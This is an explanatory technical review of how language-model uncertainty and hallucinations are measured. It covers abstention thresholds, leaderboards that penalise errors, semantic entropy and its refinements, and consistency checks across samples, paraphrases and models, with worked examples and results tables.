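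Small models may also fail to use internal information about whether a question is answerable. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions that had no definite answer or lacked a necessary passage. They compared the scores of the most likely first token of a substantive answer and the most likely first token of an abstention. The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions. Some components in earlier layers increased the models' preference for answering, and later components reduced it too little to reverse it. A small classifier that read these components made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own preference did.

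That finding concerns the third requirement, using an available estimate. It doesn't explain why a model would ignore a threshold, because Nguyen and colleagues didn't state one, and because a question with no answer is different from one whose answer the model doesn't know.

The difference between frontier and small models is also one of degree. Moon cites a study in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions even though its instructions set the threshold at 10%. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, both the frontier and the small models scored worse than a model that declines every question.

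### Leaderboards that penalise errors

AA-Omniscience is the most prominent public leaderboard with a penalty for wrong answers. Its net score, which Jackson and colleagues originally called the Omniscience Index, is

100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a),

where c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and abstaining replies. The penalty is therefore 1 and the threshold 50%. A partially correct answer scores 0, the same as an abstention, so a model that is unsure of a decimal place can round the figure without risking a penalty.

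The prompt states that abstaining is better than answering wrongly, but not how much better. A model that is 70% sure would gain 0.4 points on average by answering, yet it could reasonably abstain because the prompt says to answer only if confident. The score therefore depends partly on how a model interprets "confident".

When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Jackson and colleagues acknowledged that a model which abstained from every question would have come fourth. Scores have since risen a great deal. The current version has 3,000 questions, and Artificial Analysis warns that its scores aren't comparable with the original's, partly because it removed questions that had become too easy. These are the top three entries on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in December 2026, which are the same model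 at different levels of reasoning effort:

| Model and effort | Net score | Right | Wrong (right minus net score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 67 | 79% | about 12% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, xhigh | 65 | 78% | about 13% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | 64 | 77% | about 13% |

A model can get a high net score by knowing more or by guessing less. Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed Claude Fable 5's record score to its accuracy, not to a low hallucination rate. (Fable 5 passed 9% of the questions to Claude Opus 4.8, so the score reflects both models.) The same seems true of the later version, Fable 5.2, whose hallucination rate on this leaderboard, i / (p + i + a), is about 57%, compared with 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon.

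Artificial Analysis doesn't use the net score in its overall Intelligence Index. Accuracy makes up 10% of the index and 1 minus the hallucination rate makes up 5%. This hallucination rate can rise as a model learns, so a strong model can lose points by knowing more. Suppose a model gets 79 of 100 questions right, gets 12 wrong and declines 9. The two components contribute 10 × 0.79 + 5 × (1 − 12/21), or 10.04 points. If it then correctly answers one of the questions it had declined, the contribution falls to 10 × 0.80 + 5 × (1 − 12/20), or 10.00 points, even though its net score rises by one point.

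Some tests withhold credit for errors without deducting points. In Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, a document that meets every requirement but contains a material hallucination scores zero. This gives developers a reason to prevent hallucinations in work that would otherwise pass, but a failed attempt still scores no worse than declining the task.

### Whether any penalty is arbitrary

The obvious objection to a penalty is that nobody can say how large it should be. Kalai and colleagues accept that the harm from an error depends on the situation. Making up the meaning of an acronym usually does less harm than overstating the capacity of a lift. A penalty of 1 suits users who want any answer that is more likely right than wrong, but it is too lenient for many medical or legal questions.

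Scoring by accuracy sets the penalty for a wrong answer to zero, which is also a choice. It would be right only for someone who loses nothing by getting a false answer instead of "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues suggest testing models at several stated penalties to see whether they adjust how often they abstain. Users can then look up the results for the penalty that best matches the harm a false answer would do them.

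The choice of penalty can change which model looks better. B is level with A at L = 1, worse at L = 3 and better at L = 9. Fable 5.2's results suggest that this matters in practice. Rescoring its existing replies lowers its net score from 67 to about 43 at L = 3 and about −29 at L = 9. Gemini 4 Carbon was wrong on at most 4% of all questions, so it would stay above zero at L = 9 if it got more than about 26% right. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Fable 5.2, which might have declined more questions if it had been told that each error would lose 9 points.

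Rescoring old replies under a new penalty can't show whether a model would have answered differently if the prompt had stated that penalty. If a model gives the same replies whatever the penalty, its score is the share right minus L times the share wrong, where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. That score falls in a straight line as L rises. When the prompt stated no rule, GPT-5 got about 49% of SimpleQA right and 44% wrong, which gives a score of 0.05 at L = 1. When Kalai and colleagues stated that penalty in the prompt, GPT-5 scored 0.18, so it had adjusted its replies.

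Scoring models at several thresholds still doesn't produce a single ranking. Averaging over the thresholds requires weights, and choosing them means judging which errors matter, just as choosing between the Brier and logarithmic scores does. One model is the better choice for everyone only if it does at least as well as the other at every threshold.

More seriously, people rarely state a threshold when they ask a question. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated rule are closer to ordinary use, and that sorting replies into right, wrong and abstaining leaves no place for "I would guess". A model's behaviour may also depend more on the rule's wording than on its content. This happened with Moon's models, whose abstention rate ranged from 10% to 35% across different wordings of the same 75% threshold. Evaluators who vary the threshold therefore need to vary the wording too.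 Moon recommends reporting how often a model abstains, which questions it answers, and how its decisions change with the threshold.

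## Semantic entropy

A model that gives the same answer in different words, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", can look unsure of its answer. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping sampled answers by meaning, then measuring how spread out they are across the groups.

Entropy is 0 when one outcome has all the probability. For K possible outcomes, its maximum is ln K, reached when all of them are equally likely. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

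### The algorithm

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compute the score in four steps:

1. Sample several answers, usually ten, at temperature 1.
2. Compare each answer with the first member of every existing group. If the two entail each other, meaning that the truth of either guarantees the truth of the other, the answer joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one.
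3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, then rescale the totals so that they sum to 1.
4. Take the entropy of the result:

SE = −Σ_c P(c) ln P(c),

where P(c) is the probability of group c. A second language model decides whether one answer entails another. It also sees the question, because "Paris" on its own doesn't state anything.

Step 3 requires token probabilities, which some developers don't release. The discrete version of the method instead estimates P(c) as the number of answers in group c divided by the total number sampled. Farquhar and colleagues found that it worked about as well.

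Suppose a model gives these ten answers when asked for the capital of Australia:

| Meaning | Wordings, with number of samples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | "Canberra" (3), "It's Canberra" (2), "The capital is Canberra" (2) | 0.7 |
| Sydney | "Sydney" (1), "It's Sydney" (1) | 0.2 |
| Melbourne | "Melbourne" (1) | 0.1 |

The discrete semantic entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.80 nats. The entropy over the six exact wordings is 1.70 nats. The extra 0.9 nats come entirely from different ways of naming the same city. If the model had said "Canberra" in ten different wordings, the entropy over wordings would be 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples, while the semantic entropy would be 0.

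Each question gets a single score, so "Canberra" and "Melbourne" both get 0.80 here. An evaluator can compute AUROC directly from the score by treating low entropy as high confidence. Because the score is not a probability of being correct, the evaluator has to convert it to a scale from 0 to 1 before computing a calibration error.

### The founding experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, on five sets of questions. These covered trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, search queries and arithmetic word problems. For each question they also sampled one answer at a temperature of 0.1, had GPT-4 grade it against a reference, and checked whether the entropy of the other samples predicted the grade. The average AUROC over the 30 combinations of model and question set was:

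| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy, over exact wordings | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's activations | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy performed similarly for every model, with averages between 0.78 and 0.81, and needed no labelled examples. P(True) improved with model size, even though the prompt in the version tested included the model's own sampled answers and up to 20 graded examples.

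The method targets what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are arbitrary wrong answers that depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. They state that the method doesn't address errors learned from bad training data, systematic failures of reasoning or deliberate deception. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has an entropy of zero, so *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, objects that such methods measure consistency instead of correctness.

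Farquhar and colleagues nevertheless concluded that arbitrary errors are a principal category of mistake. They reasoned that a trained classifier can learn to spot any kind of error, yet it did worse than semantic entropy, which detects only arbitrary ones. This is weak evidence, because the classifier had only 400 training questions from each set and may have been poor. In later tests by Phillips and colleagues, a probe beat semantic entropy in three of twelve cases.

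### Checking a biography claim by claim

A paragraph contains many claims, so two versions of it rarely mean the same thing. Regenerating each sentence doesn't help much, since one version may describe a person's family and the next their profession. Farquhar and colleagues instead had a language model split each paragraph into separate claims and, for each claim, write six questions that the claim could answer. The original model then answered each question three times. They computed the entropy of these answers together with the original claim and averaged it over the six questions.

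They applied semantic entropy to GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. The biographies contained 150 claims, 45 of them false. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than either P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether a claim was likely to be true. But once the system had rejected the most doubtful 20% of claims, P(True) gave slightly better accuracy on the rest.

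The method takes a lot of computation. Checking a one-paragraph biography with about seven claims requires nearly 130 extra answers, plus the calls that write the questions and compare the answers. Farquhar and colleagues identify question writing as the main source of mistakes, because the questions sometimes miss the point of a claim.

### How grouping fails

The two-way test is too strict in one of their own examples. When they asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, two of the three answers they list gave 1 October 1998 and one gave only 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the answers fell into two groups. Estimating each group's probability from its share of the answers gives an entropy of 0.64 nats, even though the answers don't disagree.

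For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues relaxed the test, counting two answers as equivalent if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. This puts the date and the year together, but it makes the entropy depend on the order of the answers. Suppose the answers are "1998", "1 October 1998" and "5 May 1998". If "1998" comes first, both dates match it and the entropy is 0. If "1 October 1998" comes first, "5 May 1998" contradicts it and starts a second group, so the entropy is 0.64.

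Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Equivalence*, use one-way entailment instead of discarding it. They add the probability of each general answer to that of every more specific answer that entails it, rescale the totals and take the entropy over the most specific answers. They then multiply the entropy by 1 plus the share of pairs of these answers that contradict each other. In the BSkyB example, only the full date remains, so the score is 0.

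The score rises when answers contradict each other. Suppose four of ten answers are "in the 1920s", three are "1926" and three are "1929". Their semantic entropy is 1.09 nats. Dong and colleagues' method adds the four vague answers to both years, which gives each year a probability of one half and an entropy of 0.69. Because the two years contradict each other, the final score is twice that, or 1.39.

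They call the result logical graph uncertainty. The table compares its AUROC on Falcon-7b-instruct with that of kernel language entropy, a 2024 method that uses degrees of similarity instead of separate groups.

| Questions | Naive entropy | Semantic entropy | Kernel language entropy | Logical graph uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.781 | 0.824 | 0.840 | 0.849 |
| SQuAD | 0.610 | 0.667 | 0.712 | 0.714 |
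| BioASQ | 0.672 | 0.678 | 0.718 | 0.726 |
| Natural Questions | 0.700 | 0.681 | 0.732 | 0.752 |

The new method's largest gain over semantic entropy is 0.071, on Natural Questions, where even naive entropy did better than semantic entropy. The figures have margins of about ±0.04 to ±0.05, so its small lead over kernel language entropy could be due to chance. The new method had the best result in roughly half of the 96 combinations of model, question set and measure.

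Dong and colleagues found one-way entailments among the answers to 64% of TriviaQA questions and 93% of SQuAD questions, averaged over eight models. Some of these may be mistakes by the entailment model. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) tested entailment models on pairs of correct answers that differed mainly in length, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." The models gave these pairs an average similarity of only 0.29. If a language model always answers "Paris", half the time briefly and half the time at length, and the entailment model treats the two forms as different in meaning, the semantic entropy is 0.69 nats when it should be zero.

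Replacing the entailment model with a general-purpose sentence encoder causes the opposite error, in which answers that disagree are grouped as if they meant the same thing. When Hoche and colleagues changed only the key fact in an answer, the encoder still gave the two versions an average similarity of 0.91.

They therefore trained an encoder for the purpose. They sampled answers from Llama-3.1-8B, had another model label each one right or wrong, and trained the encoder to place right answers to a question close together and wrong ones further away. Replacing the usual comparison step with this encoder improved 120 of 126 test results. The best version had an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest existing method. This is good evidence that the comparison step matters more than the choice of formula. However, the training never included two wrong answers that agree,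 a case the encoder has to recognise in use.

### Temperature and the number of samples

Semantic entropy also depends on the sampling temperature. For the architect's birthplace (Lyon 60%, Lille 30%, Nantes 10%), the entropy is 0.90 nats at a temperature of 1, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.04 at 2, and it approaches 0 as the temperature does. *HACK* (2025) reports the same effect in Mistral models, where lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 increased the number of errors that looked certain. Farquhar and colleagues did not find their method particularly sensitive to the details of sampling. Both findings can be true, because changing the temperature can shift every score without much changing their order, which determines the AUROC, although a cut-off chosen at one temperature won't suit another.

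Small samples make the entropy too low on average, because they miss rare answers. If a model's true probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the true entropy is 0.80 nats, but the discrete version gives:

| Samples | Average entropy | Average entropy / ln(samples) | Chance that all samples agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 35% |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 17% |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 3% |

With three samples, more than a third of such questions would show no uncertainty. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides the entropy by its highest possible value, the logarithm of the number of samples, to make scores comparable across sample sizes. This puts the scores on the same scale from 0 to 1, but they still depend on the number of samples. In the third column, the same model looks less uncertain with ten samples than with three, although its unscaled entropy is higher.

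Estimating semantic entropy takes more samples when a question has many possible answers. In *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025), the error from one grouping method is proportional to (K + ln K)/n, where K is the number of meanings and n the number of samples. An unreliable entailment model makes estimation harder, and *Meaning-Dependent Judge Sensitivity Changes the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy* (2026) shows that the difficulty also depends on whether the entailment model is equally reliable for every meaning.

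### Comparison with newer methods

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compares 16 ways of measuring uncertainty on five models. Its 539 basic questions each have one right answer. On these, the AUROC of five of the methods was:

| Model | Entropy over wordings | Semantic entropy | Semantic density | CoCoA | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.806 | 0.807 | 0.872 | 0.781 | 0.691 |
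| Gemma 3 12B | 0.795 | 0.804 | 0.799 | 0.815 | 0.723 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.761 | 0.767 | 0.750 | 0.798 | 0.793 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.846 | 0.847 | 0.882 | 0.810 | 0.819 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.737 | 0.731 | 0.794 | 0.749 | 0.921 |
| Average | 0.789 | 0.791 | 0.819 | 0.791 | 0.789 |

Semantic density and CoCoA both score a particular answer instead of the question. Semantic density measures how much of the sampled probability lies close to the answer in meaning. CoCoA multiplies the answer's token-level uncertainty by its average dissimilarity to the samples.

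Semantic entropy's average is nearly the same as Farquhar and colleagues reported, but it is no longer the best method for any of the models. More surprisingly, grouping answers by meaning made almost no difference. One reason may be that the prompt asked for short answers, which can be rephrased in fewer ways. The study also uses a variant of the formula that doesn't rescale the group probabilities, so a long or unusual wording can still raise the score.

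Stated confidence had the lowest AUROC for the smallest model and by far the highest for GPT-4.1. The GPT-4.1 result is based on only 28 wrong answers, and it did not hold for two newer reasoning models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6. For these models, whose token probabilities are not available, the study tested stated confidence and four measures of agreement between samples. Three of the four measures identified errors better than stated confidence did.

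### Questions with several right answers

Suppose someone asks a model to name a winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics, and ten samples give ten different winners. The semantic entropy is ln 10, or 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples, even though every answer is right. A system that withholds high-entropy answers would therefore refuse to answer this question.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain why entropy works when there is one right answer and fails when there are several. They compare the model's distribution over meanings, p, with a true distribution, p*, and split the total uncertainty into two parts:

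−Σ_c p*(c) ln p(c) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p).

The first term, H(p*), is the entropy of the true distribution. It represents ambiguity, since it is above zero only if several answers are valid. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one and represents the model's ignorance.

When a question has one right answer, H(p*) is 0 and the ignorance term is −ln p(right answer). High entropy then implies ignorance, because a model that spreads its probability widely can't have put much on the right answer. Low entropy doesn't guarantee knowledge, since the model may have concentrated its probability on a wrong answer. But Tomov and colleagues prove that this must be uncommon if the model's average loss is low and it is often confident.

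Neither argument works when several answers are valid. Suppose a model gives heat, fuel and oxygen a probability of one third each, for an entropy of 1.10 nats. If the question was "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", all three are right and the model's ignorance is close to zero. But if the question was which component makes up a fifth of the air, only oxygen is right and the model's ignorance is ln 3, or 1.10 nats. Tomov and colleagues prove that for any distribution over K answers, one possible truth makes the model's ignorance zero and another makes it at least ln K, so no formula that uses only the model's distribution can distinguish the two cases.

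They tested this on questions with several valid answers and found that existing methods, including those based on entropy, performed close to chance. They estimated p* by counting how often each valid answer appears in text alongside the question's keywords. For the fire triangle, this gave 35% for heat, 36% for fuel and 29% for oxygen.

This is a questionable standard for truth-tracking. A model that answers "heat" 98% of the time and gives each of the other two answers 1% of the time never makes a mistake, but its ignorance under this definition is 1.9 nats because it doesn't match the frequencies in the text. The proof is sound, but the near-random results are for predicting a mismatch with p* rather than wrong answers.

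*Why Don't You Know?* avoids this problem by accepting any valid answer as correct. It includes a second version of each question, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." Semantic entropy's AUROC on the two versions was:

| Model | One right answer | Several right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.807 | 0.813 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.804 | 0.738 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.767 | 0.761 |
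| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.847 | 0.648 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.731 | 0.620 |

The effect was largest in the two most accurate models. The study suggests that smaller models may have learned only one valid answer and keep giving it, while larger ones have learned several and alternate between them. If so, semantic entropy can become less accurate at detecting errors as a model learns more.

### Questions that leave something out

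The third version of each question lacks a necessary detail. For example, "Which Indo-Aryan language, mainly spoken in that region, is officially recognized in India?" doesn't identify the region. The study counts a reply as correct only if it asks for clarification or declines to answer. The five models did so at most 3.5% of the time, and three never did.

The uncertainty scores were too low on underspecified questions. If a model assumes a particular region and names the same language ten times, its semantic entropy is 0, even though the user may have meant a different region. Across the methods, scores on these questions were lower than scores on ordinary questions that the model got wrong.

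The study's main measure compares the accuracy gained by rejecting uncertain answers with the gain from a perfect ranking, so that 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Averaged over the five models, the results were:

| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with underspecified | All three types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
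| Entropy over wordings | 0.587 | 0.425 | 0.439 | 0.426 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

All 16 methods did worse on average when the questions allowed several answers or lacked a detail. Semantic entropy held up better than most, and on the full mixture of questions only the entropy over wordings scored higher, by 0.001. Changing the cut-off can't correct both problems, because a stricter one withholds more right answers to questions that allow several, and a looser one releases more guesses about what the user meant.

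### Separating ambiguity from ignorance

The proof by Tomov and colleagues doesn't rule out methods that use more than the distribution of answers. Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, have a second model read the question and the conflicting answers. For example, when they asked a model who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, some answers named Arthur Meighen, noting that he took office in July, while others named Robert Borden, noting that he served until July. The answers agree on the facts and differ only in how they interpret "in 1920".

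The second model attributes each case of high entropy to an ambiguous question, missing knowledge or both. To test these labels, Nan and colleagues clarified the questions and sampled new answers. If ambiguity was the cause, the entropy should fall sharply. The average reductions on AmbigQA, a set of questions that people can read in different ways, were:

| Model | Ambiguous question | Both | Missing knowledge |
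|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 37.1% | 28.1% | 24.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 42.1% | 32.3% | 30.2% |

The order is as predicted, but the differences are modest. Some reduction would probably have occurred without clarification, because the researchers selected questions with a high first measurement. This selection should affect all three categories, so the evidence for the labels is the gap of about 12 or 13 points between the first and last categories. On a set of elementary science questions, the gap for GPT-3.5 Turbo was only 4 points. Nan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent labels of the true cause, so they could not calculate how often the second model was right.

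An alternative is to detect ambiguity before the model answers. In *Mind the Ambiguity*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite clear medical exam questions as vague ones, then trained a probe on another model's activations to tell the two apart. If the probe's score is above a cut-off, the system asks the user for more detail. Across four models, this raised accuracy by an average of 9.48%. The probe runs on the question alone, so it needs no repeated sampling and can detect a vague question even if the model would have answered it consistently. But both kinds of training question are artificial, and the probe may have partly learned to recognise the style of the rewriting. It could be less accurate on questions that patients write themselves.

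## Consistency across samples, phrasings and models

Semantic entropy treats agreement between answers as a sign that they are right. Many other methods rely on the same inference, which has three premises:

1. The question has one right answer and many possible wrong ones.
2. A model that knows the answer will give it nearly every time.
3. A model that doesn't know the answer will make different mistakes on different occasions.

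If all three premises hold, answers that agree are probably right. The first fails for questions with several right answers. The third is the most doubtful, because whatever caused one wrong answer may also cause the next.

Suppose two models each answer 70% of questions correctly, and both are wrong on a share b of the questions. Both are then right on a share 0.4 + b. If two wrong answers coincide with probability s, the chance that a shared answer is right is

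(0.4 + b) / (0.4 + b + s × b).

| Relationship between the models' errors | b | s | Chance that a shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, with three equally likely wrong options | 0.09 | 0.33 | 94% |
| Independent, but one wrong option is more tempting | 0.09 | 0.60 | 90% |
| Also concentrated on the same questions | 0.20 | 0.60 | 83% |
| Identical | 0.30 | 1 | 70% |

In the last row the models always agree, so their agreement is no evidence of whether they are right. The same arithmetic applies to two answers from one model. An evaluator can look for agreement in four ways, and each leaves a possible cause of shared errors in place.

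| Check | What changes | What could still cause a shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated samples | The random draw | The model and the wording |
| Paraphrases | The wording | The model |
| Different models | The model | Similar training text, or a misleading question |
| Logically related questions | The claim | The model |

### Sampling the same model again

*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) introduced a check for longer texts that needs no external source of facts and no access to the model's internals. The model writes several more texts from the same prompt, and the evaluator tests whether they support each sentence of the first one. *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) lists five ways to compare them: sentence similarity, questions about the text, counts of word sequences, an entailment model, and a prompt that asks a language model to judge. With the judging prompt, a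 sentence that four of five texts fail to support scores 0.8. This method was the most accurate, but it takes a lot of computation.

The original test used 238 passages by GPT-3, most of them about people. *SelfCheck-Eval* (Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues, 2026) applied several consistency checks to these passages and to GPT-4o's solutions to 998 competition mathematics problems. The checks worked well on the biographies. On mathematics, they detected wrong solutions but struggled to recognise right ones. Two right solutions can reach the same answer by different methods, so differences between the texts don't imply an error. The score, the area under a precision-recall curve, also makes right solutions look harder to recognise than they are, because random guessing gets a score equal to the share of items in the class. Only 14% of the solutions were fully right, compared with 27% of the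 sentences in the biographies.

For short answers, the simplest measure is the majority share, the proportion of samples that give the most common answer. The best evidence for it comes from Nakkiran and colleagues, who found that this share is well calibrated in base models that answer directly. They ran more than 650 experiments on two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions, sampling 50 answers to each question. Base models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as large ones. If a model is calibrated in this sense, an answer that all 50 samples share is almost always right.

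They also found a way to predict, without any correctness labels, when the share is trustworthy. They trained a small add-on to each of several Qwen2.5 models to predict the distribution of the model's answers from the question alone. The model tended to be well calibrated where the add-on predicted this distribution well. Base models that reasoned first were underconfident on school mathematics, because their most common answer was almost always right but often only a modest share of the samples gave it.

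Most people use post-trained models, for which the case is weaker. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version trained on example replies were fairly well calibrated, but a version also trained on preferences between replies was not. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 students collected from the GPT-4.1 family, sampling each question 50 times. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, the results were:

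| Model | Average majority share | Majority answer right | Rank correlation between share and correctness | Wrong when at least 80% agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 40% | 0.21 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 52% | 0.35 | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason | 79% | 58% | 0.38 | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 0.20 | 48% |

GPT-4.1 agreed with itself most but was no more accurate than the mini version. On 28% of the questions, every student who tested GPT-4.1 got a wrong answer with high agreement, so these errors recurred across sampling runs. Some of the questions may be faulty. For every model, agreement was more informative on AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, with correlations from 0.31 to 0.59. This fits the first premise, since wrong answers are less likely to coincide when there are a thousand possible answers instead of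 four.

Ding's main results don't cover models trained to reason. In a small test with ten samples for each of 48 GPQA questions, the correlation was 0.74 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.44 for Claude Opus 4.7, so agreement can be a strong signal for some models. Agreement can save computation even when the signal is weak. A rule that stopped sampling once the answers agreed used 60% fewer samples with no increase in errors.

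More samples can't reveal an error that all of them share. Suppose a model estimates a quantity, and each estimate is

truth + b + e,

where b is an error specific to the question and e varies randomly between samples. The spread of the samples shows how large e tends to be, and averaging many samples removes it, but neither reveals anything about b. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found this pattern in Fermi estimation, which means making rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. After subtracting the average error on each question, the study found almost no correlation between the errors of two samples from the same model (between −0.010 and 0.032). The samples were independent of each other, but they varied around the wrong value.

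A false claim in a long answer can lead to more false claims, because the model continues from the text it has already written. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied runs of such claims by four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later claims in a run than on the first. There were nearly four times as many later claims as first ones, so the measure was weakest on the most common kind of false claim.

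### Errors that repeat

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested how well several confidence scores separate right answers from two kinds of error. For each question, they took a model's greedy answer and sampled 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. They classed a wrong greedy answer as a repeated error if all 15 samples had the same meaning, and as an arbitrary error otherwise. The table gives the range of AUROC over four models (7 to 14 billion parameters) and two sets of questions, TriviaQA and SciQ (science).

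| Confidence score | Arbitrary errors | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Correctness probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Correctness probe plus a second model's activations | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

The result for semantic entropy follows partly from how the errors were selected. Repeated errors have zero entropy, so a right answer can at best tie with them. If a share z of the right answers also have zero entropy, the AUROC is z/2, which is 0.45 when z is 0.9. It can slightly exceed 0.5 if the entropy comes from a fresh set of samples. The selection also inflates the result for semantic entropy on arbitrary errors, because at least one sample disagrees for each of them.

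The results for P(True) and the probe are better evidence that repeated errors are hard to detect, since neither score was used in the selection. Both did worse on repeated errors in every comparison. The probe still did far better than chance, so the activations contain some information about correctness that the samples don't show.

Whether an error counts as repeated also depends on the temperature. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model gives one wrong answer 80% of the time and one other answer 20% of the time. All 15 samples will give that wrong answer 4% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to 94%, and all 15 samples will give it 40% of the time. Some of the errors that Tan and colleagues classed as repeated would therefore vary under ordinary sampling.

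They also counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Arbitrary errors were much rarer in larger models, while repeated errors were about as common or slightly more common. A detector that looks for disagreement will therefore miss a larger share of a large model's mistakes, because repeated errors make up more of the total.

A second model can help detect repeated errors if it makes different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a repeated error. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read the first model's answer, trained a probe on the second model's activations, and combined its score with that of the first model's probe. This raised the AUROC on repeated errors in all eight cases.

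A second model can help both by supplying different information and by being a better model. For Qwen2.5-7B's repeated errors on SciQ, its own probe had an AUROC of 0.825. A probe on Llama 3.2 3B scored slightly lower (0.813), but combining the two gave 0.845, so the models supplied different information. A probe on the much larger Llama 3.1 70B reached 0.874 alone and 0.879 combined with Qwen's, so nearly all of that improvement came from using a better model.

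### Rephrasing the question

A model may consistently give one answer to one wording of a question and a different answer to another. When Ding reordered the options of 48 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer stayed the same for only 35% of them, and GPT-4.1's for 56%. Both models chose the option in position D less often than chance, whatever its content. Some of the agreement between repeated samples was therefore due to the position of the options.

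Accuracy can hide this instability. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tested 16 models on eight benchmarks with several versions of each prompt. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama 2 13B Chat answered about 35% correctly. Reordering the options barely changed that figure, but it changed the model's answer on about 60% of the questions. Llama 3 8B Instruct had nearly the same accuracy but changed its answer on only 31%. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions, most errors persisted when the prompt changed.

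Ganesh and colleagues then tested whether four detection scores, including a version of SelfCheckGPT, were related more closely to correctness or to consistency. They counted a question as consistent if two randomly chosen prompts gave the same answer at least 80% of the time. For each model, they compared the average scores of right and wrong answers, and of consistent and inconsistent ones. Across three benchmarks, the difference was statistically significant in 6 of 12 tests for correctness and 11 of 12 for consistency.

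They conclude that these methods detect consistency and not correctness, but the evidence supports only the weaker conclusion that the scores depend more reliably on consistency than on correctness. Half of the tests found a relationship with correctness. On one benchmark, the SelfCheckGPT version separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly than consistent answers from inconsistent ones (p = 0.001 compared with 0.058). The tests also compared averages across models, which shows little about how well a score works on individual answers.

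In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim and colleagues use rephrasing to classify errors. They ask a model the same question in up to 30 wordings, with different instructions and sampling settings but no added hints. If the original answer is wrong, they give the question one of three labels:

- Semantic illusion: at least one variant produces the right answer.
- Expressed uncertainty: no variant produces the right answer, and at least one produces a reply such as "I don't know" or "I'm not sure, but maybe".
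- Confabulation: every variant produces a wrong answer with no sign of uncertainty.

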